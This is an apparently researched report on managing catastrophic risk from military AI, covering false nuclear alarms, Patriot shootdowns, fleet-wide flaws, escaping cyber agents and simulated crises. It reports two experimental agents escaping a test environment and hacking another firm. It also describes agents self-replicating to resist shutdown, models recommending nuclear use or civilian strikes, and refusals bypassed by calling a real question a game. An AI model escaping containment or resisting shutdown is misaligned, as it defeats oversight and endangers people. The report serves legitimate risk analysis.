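# Managing the risk of catastrophic military uses of artificial intelligence

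## What is a catastrophic military use of AI, and what does managing its risk involve?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to guide drones, sort intelligence, propose targets and protect networks. When one of these systems fails, the damage is usually no worse than in an ordinary military accident, such as a lost aircraft or a strike on the wrong building. A few uses could contribute to far worse disasters, up to nuclear war. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, by Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, notes that uncontrolled global war is one of the oldest ways people have imagined total disaster.

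Risk management means finding possible harms in advance, judging how serious they are, reducing them, and deciding who may accept the remaining risk. The aviation and nuclear power industries have refined it over decades. Applying it to military AI requires some agreement on what counts as a catastrophe, but published definitions differ widely.

### Where catastrophe begins

Congress gave one definition in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. As printed in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, it covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its examples include nuclear war and threats from emerging technologies. This threshold is high but not numerical. The act also defines a "catastrophic incident", which requires only extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in one area.

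*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, uses a threshold of more than 10 million deaths or more than $10 trillion in damage, taken from a paper for the UN's disaster-reduction office. The study explains that this threshold isn't enough, because it makes sense only for new or sudden events (cancer kills about 10 million people a year) and would miss a collapse of government that killed few people. It therefore looks at four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as bodily health.

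*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, classifies crises by the response they demand rather than by the number of deaths. Emergencies require local crisis management, and disasters require regional management. A catastrophe demands the highest levels of state response, and its effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged. An existential event threatens to overwhelm every state.

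A single nuclear weapon exploding over a city would probably kill fewer than 10 million people, and whether the harm was on a "global scale" would be open to dispute. Under the CNAS scheme, it is clearly a catastrophe. That classification is more useful for deciding whether to field a military system, since nobody should approve one on the ground that it could cause no more than one nuclear explosion. A sensible working definition of catastrophic risk is therefore a risk of harm far beyond a normal military accident, such as nuclear use, war between major powers or mass civilian death.

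The lower threshold for a catastrophe is unclear. On 28 February 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) treats the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without adequately checking the underlying intelligence. The working definition does not count Minab as a catastrophe. Objecting to that exclusion is reasonable, because the same mistake in a different system could do much greater harm.

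### Four kinds of military AI

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone with no radio link to its operators flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Its software chose the target, most likely propane tanks, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The drone missed and struck an apartment building, killing three people. Investigators found that two of the drones from the attack contained a consumer minicomputer that retails from $249.

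People had still sent the drone towards a particular petrol station but had not designated the object it should strike. Both armies routinely use a more limited method, "last-mile autonomy", in which an operator designates the target and software keeps the drone on it for the final seconds after jamming cuts the link. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, define autonomous weapons in almost identical words, but *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes continuing disagreement over what the term means.

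Decision-support systems advise people and do not release weapons. In the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which, according to Agahi, made targeting much faster.

AI can also be used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, procedures and people that provide warning and direct or restrain nuclear forces. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, calls this the most serious long-term risk of military AI. Current uses appear modest. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, cite NC3 cybersecurity as an example of current work and judge that nuclear applications are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office functions.

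Military cyber agents would plan and carry out steps of a network attack or defence with little supervision. There are few public examples. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that US models such as ChatGPT have greatly boosted Iranian cyber operations, but this shows AI assistance rather than an agent acting alone. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) describes a civilian case that comes closer, in which two experimental OpenAI agents escaped the sealed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills in 2026 and broke into another AI firm, Hugging Face.

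### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe the human role in such systems. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system starts, as at Zaporizhzhia.

These are not agreed legal categories (Outlook India, *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, 2026), and how much control people actually have depends on a system's design, its deployment and whether an operator can intervene in time. People can also set limits before launch. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its own target but relied on a map that people had drawn.

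A person in the loop may contribute very little. An officer who sees only the software's conclusion and has seconds to respond has little basis for refusing it, even with the authority to do so. There is also pressure to drop the requirement for human involvement. Semafor reports that UK defence officials are considering whether people must always choose targets, and that one of them argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

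### The cycle, applied to a missile-warning tool

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) cites a review that found five risk management steps common to most industries: planning, identification, analysis, treatment and monitoring. For military systems, it helps to separate two decisions that this list includes within other steps: whether the estimated risk is tolerable, and who accepts the risk that remains after treatment. The cycle then has six steps: identify, analyse, evaluate, treat, accept and monitor.

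Suppose an air force wants software that reads satellite and radar data and alerts an operator to possible missile launches. According to Agahi, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing similar software for the US Space Force in 2024, which would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks.

**Identify.** The obvious hazard is a false alarm. The system may also dismiss a real missile as clutter, and with the same data and the same model, a setting that raises fewer false alarms will generally miss more launches. Sensors may fail, and an adversary may forge a signal or build a missile unlike anything in the training data. Operators may develop automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence that should make them doubt it. Even a correct detection can mislead, because deciding whether a launch is a threat takes political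 and military context that the software may lack. To find hazards that nobody has listed, Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red-teaming, in which testers probe a system without confining themselves to known categories of failure.

**Analyse.** This step involves working out how each hazard could lead to harm, and how often. In the false alarm example, using invented numbers, the tool wrongly flags ten launches a year. The operator fails to catch one in a hundred of these false reports, and a separate radar check fails to catch one in a hundred of those the operator misses. A false report therefore gets past both checks 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or about once in a thousand years.

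Suppose the same software also interprets the radar data. The flaw that causes the first error may also cause the second. If it always does, the radar check adds no protection and the figure rises to once in ten years. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one flaw makes supposedly separate safeguards fail together.

US security agencies often use a rougher formula, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends treating this formula as a heuristic, because its terms are not independent. For example, an adversary who learns how an AI tool classifies missiles may change how its missiles look.

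**Evaluate.** Judging whether once in a thousand years is acceptable requires a limit on risk, preferably set before anyone sees the estimate. For aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturer, sets the limit at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set such limits, or tolerances, for AI too. For the warning tool, a tolerance might cap the yearly chance that a false launch report reaches national leaders as confirmed.

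An assessment of a military AI tool should include the risk of not using it. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, and software that recognises a faulty sensor might prevent the next one. Willis and colleagues use the term net risk for the risk that remains after counting a technology's benefits and safeguards. A tool with alarming failure modes can still reduce risk overall, but someone has to show that it does.

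To **treat** a risk, an organisation can try to prevent the hazard, interrupt the chain from hazard to harm, limit the damage, or prepare to recover. For missile warning, early measures are the most valuable because nobody can recall a ballistic missile. The air force could use the software only to check sensors for faults, run the radar on separate software, or make the display show how uncertain each classification is. Campos and colleagues propose tying safeguards to measurements in advance. For example, if testing found more than a set rate of false tracks, the air force would need a set level of independent confirmation in place. The risk tolerance and the error rate together determine the minimum strength of the safeguard.

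**Accept.** Some risk will remain after all this, and a named official who understands the analysis and has the authority to refuse should decide whether to accept it. An official who accepts a small added chance of mistaken nuclear war does so on behalf of whole populations, including foreign ones who had no say, whereas a company that accepts a fire risk in its own warehouse mostly risks its own property. This is a good reason to have an auditor who doesn't answer to the people eager to field the system.

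**Monitor.** Once the tool is in use, the air force would track false alarms and how often operators overrule it. If they overrule it less often, the software may have improved or they may have stopped checking its output, and someone would have to test the operators to find out which. New missiles, new sensors and software updates all require repeating the analysis from the start. The air force also needs to remain able to return to the earlier version.

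### Accident, misuse and structural risk

The warning tool could cause harm by accident, for example by mistaking a scientific rocket for an attack. Misuse is deliberate, as when an adversary feeds the sensors false data or a commander uses the tool for a purpose nobody approved. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports growing use of AI in "left of launch" work, which aims to predict a missile launch and stop it before it happens. A commander could be tempted to use the warning tool this way, even though it was built to screen out false tracks and is a poor basis for striking first.

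Structural risk arises from how several actors' systems and incentives interact. Suppose the tool works perfectly and lets one country respond faster. Its rival, fearing a faster first strike, automates its own warning system and tests it less. Both countries now have less time to think, though no system has malfunctioned or been misused.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, draws a parallel with the First World War, when unrestricted submarine warfare went from unthinkable to general practice after its first use. Kilian also stresses that the categories overlap, since a race can push an untested system into service and the system can then fail by accident.

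The distinction matters because the six-step cycle usually covers one system belonging to one owner. It can handle accidents fairly well, and misuse if the analysts think like an adversary, but it can miss structural risk entirely. For example, two countries could each approve a warning tool after a careful review and still both end up worse off, because the danger comes from the two tools together.

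### Learning without losses

Ordinary risk management relies on records of frequent small losses. An insurer sees thousands of car crashes a year, so it quickly finds out if its estimates are wrong. Nobody has such a record for nuclear war. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945, but this is weaker evidence of low risk than it sounds. If the chance of nuclear use were 1 per cent a year, there would still be a 44 per cent chance of going 81 years without it. If it were 0.01 per cent a year, that chance would be 99 per cent. The outcome is only about twice as likely under the lower estimate, although the two estimates differ a hundredfold.

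Willis and colleagues found published estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80 per cent, and little empirical evidence of any kind on the risk from AI. They built their assessment around the processes by which each disaster might unfold rather than around probabilities, marking which links are well understood and looking for places to intervene. This kind of analysis can identify a weak safeguard even when nobody knows how often it will fail.

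Near misses provide some of the missing evidence. The New Republic recounts that warning crews during the Cold War mistook a flock of geese for a Soviet bombing raid. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), a siren sounded in a Soviet bunker in September 1983 and the word "Launch" flashed on a screen. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Readers could conclude that the safeguards worked or that they depended on one man's judgement, but the incident alone isn't enough to estimate how often other officers would do the same.

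AI makes the shortage worse because the systems change faster than evidence about them accumulates. The warning tool might classify thousands of objects correctly over several years, and its operators would reasonably come to trust it. But all of those objects would have been satellites, test flights and other peacetime traffic, so the air force would still have no record of how the tool and its operators perform during an attack or a crisis in which one seems likely.

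## How could AI in weapons or command systems cause a catastrophe?

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so the evidence comes from accidents that fell short of one, most of them involving much simpler software. Computers have falsely reported nuclear attacks, an air defence system has shot down friendly aircraft, and malicious code has spread around the world. Other possible causes of catastrophe, such as two automated forces escalating against each other, have no known military precedent and are supported only by reasoning.

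### False warnings of nuclear attack

The most direct path to catastrophe is a false nuclear warning. A computer mistakenly reports incoming missiles, officers pass the report up the chain of command, and a leader with a few minutes to decide launches a strike in response. The first steps in this sequence have happened several times.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, falsely showed a Soviet missile attack. Software that simulated an attack had somehow entered the live display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president on board. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the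 exact failure.

A failing 46-cent chip caused the false missile alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD's computers constantly sent other command posts a count of incoming missiles, normally 000, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, saw a count of 2 missiles and then 200. It ordered crews to their aircraft to start the engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, so commanders called off the alert after about half an hour. Programmers then added a check for the error. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the error recurred on 6 June and the check did not catch it immediately.

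During one of these alarms an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, and told him that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from phoning the president when a third call reported that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places them on 3 June 1980, which fits an alarm that started at about 2.25 a.m. in Washington.

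People broke the chain by comparing the display with independent sensors. This comparison was hard to make. In June 1980 Strategic Air Command had its own feed from satellites and some radars, but it still had crews start their engines because of a number on a screen. The bad messages also went to several command posts, so an officer who phoned another post to check might have received false confirmation. AI that merges every sensor into one threat assessment would make the comparison harder, unless officers can still see the unmerged data and know that it reaches them through separate software.

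In September 1983, Soviet software classified satellite signals as a missile launch and automatically sent a warning up the chain of command. Stanislav Petrov judged the alarm false. It came at a tense time, when the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Popular accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war probably go too far, because at least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory before launching missiles. A state that can wait this long can avoid launching on a false alarm even if every level of command believes it. According to Bruce Blair, a nuclear analyst whose views the National Security Archive summarises, American planning moved the other way in the late 1970s, when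 an option to launch under attack weakened the older requirement to confirm the attack first.

Brown assured Carter that because people checked the data, there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Scott Sagan of Stanford University thought this too optimistic, because the same fault during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test could have led officers to launch bombers or worse. Sagan has the better argument, because the American safeguards worked in 1979 and 1980 when there was no acute crisis between the two countries, and nobody knows how they would have worked during one.

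### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. Nobody intervened in time to prevent either shootdown. Patriot's software tracks and classifies objects in the air. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until a person approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it.

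Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, traces the problem back decades in *Patriot Wars*. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked much lower, among ordinary aircraft, and its rigid software handled ambiguous objects poorly. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

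The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile. With some 60 batteries deployed, there were millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could produce a shootdown. The Army had trained crews to trust the software. That trust was justified against missiles, since Patriot engaged all nine and none did any damage. But friendly aircraft accounted for two of its eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

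The Patriot's software mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. The crew also had little outside help. British investigators found that the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby so that someone would check again before Patriot fired, but this didn't save the F-18. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on the F-18 instead.

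The director either didn't know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in, and one order removed the safeguard. If firing had required a separate command, a change in a launcher's status could not have caused a launch. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews did what they were trained to do.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley is less hopeful, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then suddenly taking over. One general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped letting Patriot units decide whether to fire. The units didn't fire again during the campaign, but Hawley points out that it was lucky no more ballistic missiles came, because they often arrive too quickly for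 this arrangement to work.

Such mistakes have continued. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. The misidentification alone does not show that automation was at fault.

### Bad advice in a nuclear crisis

Few states seem to want a machine that can order a nuclear launch. The Soviet Union came closest to building one in the 1980s with Perimeter, a semi-automatic system. If Perimeter detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it could pass launch orders through a few officers in a bunker.

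Faulty advice is a more likely danger, and it could start outside the nuclear forces. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but considered its use in neighbouring systems almost certain. For example, a language model might summarise intelligence on troop movements and wrongly describe an exercise as preparation for war. Analysts could then include the summary in a wider assessment, which planners could use to draft options for a president. By the time the president sees those options, everyone involved may have forgotten that software wrote the original summary.

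Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear planning. An adviser could then ask for the original evidence, though Shanahan concedes that a crisis may leave no time to ask. The Patriot crews' trust in their software makes this route more believable, but the nuclear version is still hypothetical. Leaders may also be warier of machines than crews are. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports that players in a tabletop exercise trusted human sources more than machines.

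### One flaw across a fleet

Weapons that run the same software can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose an army sends out 1,000 autonomous drones, each with a one in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong kind of target. If the errors are independent, the army should expect one bad attack per operation, and the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. Now suppose all the errors come from one shared flaw, triggered by something like snow or an unfamiliar uniform in one operation out of 1,000. The average is still one bad attack per operation, but when the flaw is triggered, all 1,000 drones attack the wrong targets. Testing single drones in varied conditions would give the same error rate in both cases.

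Patriot is again the nearest precedent. Friendly aircraft identify themselves by answering a coded radio signal, and the Defense Science Board found that Mode IV, the system used for this in 2003, performed very poorly. Many training exercises had already exposed the weakness, and the board was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. The whole force relied on this equipment, so replacing one battery or crew would not have removed the fault.

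Machine learning adds flaws that are harder to find. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Developers who repeatedly adjust a model to pass tests in temperate Europe may even make it perform worse in tropical places that its training data covered.

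Such a failure would become a catastrophe if the fleet killed very large numbers of civilians or attacked another nuclear power's forces. An army could prevent this by giving new software to a few units first and keeping part of the fleet on different software. It could also set limits on area and flying time that apply even when target recognition fails. No whole fleet of autonomous weapons is known to have failed in this way.

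### Machines reacting to machines

After the June 1980 alarms, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see the American alert on their own warning systems and set off a chain reaction. One official would not rule it out, and hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. That chain reaction would have continued only if people on both sides kept responding, but automated weapons could continue one without human involvement.

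Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an AI weapon on a border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the other side has a similar weapon, it correctly detects incoming fire and shoots back. The fighting spreads to drones and artillery, and both governments learn of a battle that neither ordered. Either government could stop this early by requiring a person's approval to fire across the border, or by building in a pause, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. But the side that pauses may lose soldiers if the attack is real. This scenario is based only on reasoning, and it would probably take several bad human decisions to turn a border battle into a war between major powers.

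### Hunting for hidden nuclear forces

AI could also help start a nuclear war while working as intended. Nuclear states want to be able to retaliate after a first strike, so they hide some of their weapons in submarines or on mobile launchers. Maas and colleagues suggest that better and cheaper naval drones could track the submarines. A state that thought it could destroy all of its rival's hidden weapons might be tempted to strike first. The rival might fear this and use its weapons before losing them. Shanahan thinks the problem is worse if either side also automates its decisions or launches.

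Using AI to track a rival's nuclear forces could cause a catastrophe even if the tracking fails, because a state may act on what it fears its rival can do. Drones that loiter near nuclear forces only to watch them could look like scouts for an attack. Better software won't solve this, and more accurate tracking could make it worse. To prevent this, states would have to agree to keep drones away from each other's submarines, or make their own forces harder to find.

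The technology may also work less well than expected. Maas and colleagues cite an argument that armies will struggle to collect enough reliable images of targets such as mobile launchers to train the software. No known crisis has followed this path, so the case for it comes from deterrence theory.

### Deliberate deception

An adversary could deliberately cause many of these errors. Wehsener and colleagues describe forging the datasets used to train a model or tampering with the live data it receives. Shanahan adds faking audio or video of political and military leaders. The attacker might want to provoke a response, or to make officers doubt everything they see, which could leave them unable to act. Maas and colleagues also discuss "catalytic" escalation, in which a third party's interference starts a war between two nuclear states.

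Parts of this route have precedents. In 2010 the Stuxnet malware reached Iranian nuclear centrifuges even though their operators had kept the system off outside networks. Wehsener and colleagues recommend assuming that someone has already broken into even nuclear command networks. There is no public example of an attacker tricking an AI system into causing a nuclear alert.

The most promising place to intervene is between the warning and the response. A second source of information helps if the attacker has to fool it separately. A direct line to the other government also helps if each side can verify the caller without relying on a familiar face or voice.

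### Cyber agents that spread

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that autonomous cyber weapons are a more credible route to catastrophe than rogue physical ones, because software can copy itself, while a drone that escapes its operators eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition.

In their scenario, a state builds an agent to threaten an enemy's electricity, fuel and water, and rushes it into service because rivals are doing the same. The agent escapes during an operation or a test. It copies itself across foreign networks, perhaps dividing its model among many machines so that shutting some down doesn't stop the rest. Eventually it disables services that people need to live, possibly in countries that had no part in the conflict.

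In mid-2025 Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. But they found AI tools that could handle nearly all of the seven stages of a typical cyberattack. The tools were weakest at the last stage, in which an agent must decide what to do on an unfamiliar network without supervision. In 2026 two experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, so the possibility of escape is now much less speculative.

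One objection is that AI agents are too fragile to work alone against an enemy who is trying to confuse them. Dubber and Lazar reply that network traffic follows fixed formats and is easier to interpret than a battlefield. They point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs of a few hundred kilobytes each that did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017, although they could not adapt. Another objection is that defenders would notice a large model being copied. Dubber and Lazar cite data thefts in which hundreds of gigabytes left company networks without timely detection, though they admit that a model divided among distant machines would run slowly.

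WannaCry and NotPetya are good evidence that malicious code can spread out of control, but weaker evidence that this could cause a catastrophe. Their small size helped them spread, whereas a capable AI model needs powerful hardware wherever it runs. The $14 billion in damage they caused is also only about one seven-hundredth of the $10 trillion threshold that RAND used. The safeguards Dubber and Lazar propose still make sense. Operators can divide networks so that an intruder in a water plant can't reach the power grid, and keep manual controls that work when the computers don't. Both measures would also help against ordinary hackers.

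### Are drone swarms a smaller danger?

Maas and colleagues argue that the ways AI could lead to nuclear war matter more than swarms of autonomous drones. They define a global catastrophe as at least one million deaths across several regions of the world, within several years at most. Nuclear war could easily exceed that. By one estimate, the US war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people. They think drone swarms are unlikely to reach the threshold soon, largely because of cost and production constraints.

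On cost, Maas and colleagues start from an estimate by Anthony Aguirre. He assumes that a drone costs $100, that half of the drones kill one person each, and that delivery doubles the price, so killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and $40 million. A single B61 nuclear bomb costs about $4.9 million, excluding the aircraft. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but not dramatically so. On production, they cite a 2019 forecast by the defence information company Janes that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones over the next decade.

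The war in Ukraine has made that forecast obsolete. First-person-view (FPV) drones are small aircraft that an operator steers into a target using a video feed, and they cost $300 to $400 each. Ukraine produced about 3 million of them in 2025, according to Just Security. At that rate, Ukraine matched Janes's ten-year world total for attack drones about every six hours, although Janes was probably counting larger aircraft.

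Figures for 2026 are higher still, but they measure different things:

| Source | Figure for Ukraine in 2026 |
|---|---|
| National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) | Capacity for more than 8 million FPV drones a year |
| Wall (2026), in *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* | More than 7 million drones planned |
| Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* | 10 million drones a year, according to President Zelensky |
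| TechRadar | 5 to 6 million air and naval drones, according to independent analysts |

Even at the lowest figure, production is not a serious barrier. On Aguirre's assumptions, killing a million people would take 2 million drones. Delivery would double the price of each $350 drone, bringing the total to $1.4 billion, which many governments could afford.

Aguirre's kill rate now looks like the weakest assumption. If half of the 3 million FPV drones from 2025 had each killed someone, they would have killed 1.5 million people. The real toll was far lower, because soldiers take cover and jam the drones' signals, and many drones are aimed at vehicles. Civilians would be easier targets. Autonomy also removes the need for a pilot, as the drone that chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia showed, but someone would still have to bring small drones within range of their targets.

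Maas and colleagues are probably still right to put nuclear routes first, but the scarcity of drones is no longer a good reason. A better reason is that a swarm has to reach its victims and kill them a few at a time, whereas existing nuclear missiles could kill millions within an hour of a single decision. The ranking also depends on a high death-toll threshold, which a swarm that killed 100,000 people in one city would not reach.

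## How do AI models and their human operators behave in simulated crises?

For an AI model's bad advice to start a war, the model has to give the advice and a person has to act on it. Researchers have tested these steps separately, by putting language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, through simulated crises and by observing whether people follow a machine's advice. Nobody can estimate the probability of a real war from these results, but they give good reason to doubt that human approval alone is a sufficient safeguard.

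### Models as leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose its actual move. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

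Payne reports that 95 per cent of games reached tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear strikes on the battlefield, or a higher level of escalation. One of the higher levels is only a threat of a larger strike, so some of these games may not have involved a nuclear explosion. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves.

All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. The game randomly raised some nuclear moves by one to three rungs, without telling the opponent, to imitate technical failures and unauthorised acts. In one of the two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets", so a person who approved the plan would have approved only a limited strike, even though the result was full nuclear war.

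GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it was so cautious that it lost to both of the other models every time, and it reached the tactical nuclear level in only one of six appearances. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that included them. Still, someone who tested the model only in games without deadlines would have misjudged it.

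No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but the game's rules explain at least part of it. The side that made the more aggressive move gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. Conceding therefore meant losing territory, and the rules did not count a peaceful settlement as a win.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied which targets AI models would bomb. In each of 90 simulations, a single model played all six invented nations in an air war lasting 14 turns. Each nation chose three actions a turn from a list of 30, five of which were strikes on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps. The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on such sites. At least one nation ordered such a strike in 67 per cent of the simulations with Meta's Llama 3.1, about a third of those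 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 17 per cent of those with Google's Gemini 2.5.

Drinkall also assigned a rough casualty figure, based on past attacks, to each type of strike on a civilian or dual-use site, such as a railway station. The average figure rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after one or two questions would have missed this increase.

Half of the listed actions were strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression. Even so, the models clearly avoided civilian targets. Six nations each made three choices a turn for 14 turns, or 252 choices in total, and one option in six was a civilian strike, so choosing at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes per simulation. Llama averaged 3.5 and Gemini 0.9, which still violates a rule that allows no exceptions.

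### Models as advisers

Armed forces are more likely to ask a model for advice than to put it in charge. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) tested eight models as advisers. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that also builds planning software for the Pentagon. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. The team varied the wording and the country receiving the advice, then asked every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

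In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. The models recommended threatening nuclear use much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. Advice to make such threats would be dangerous if real opponents reacted to them as the models in Payne's games did.

The advice also depended on which country was asking. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because states have different nuclear doctrines. In a sample that the team read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

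Models also changed their advice when the same question was repeated, which is harder to excuse. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once can't know that another run would have given different advice. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, however. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

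Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language of the prompt could change a model's advice on launching a nuclear strike. Nine models advised a country that could destroy a non-nuclear rival with no risk of retaliation. The prompt included the leaders' expectation that they would win, but left out ethics and casualties. In a version where the country would win even without a nuclear strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the English prompt, adding an instruction to reason in English raised the figure to 93 per cent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37 per cent. Five of the other models recommended a launch in most runs regardless of language.

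Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. An armed force therefore can't rely on a model to refuse, since a planner might unintentionally prevent the refusal by describing a real question as an exercise.

### What has changed since 2024

Earlier research relied more on wargames, simulated conflicts in which players respond to a scenario. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run eight invented nations. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, most models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

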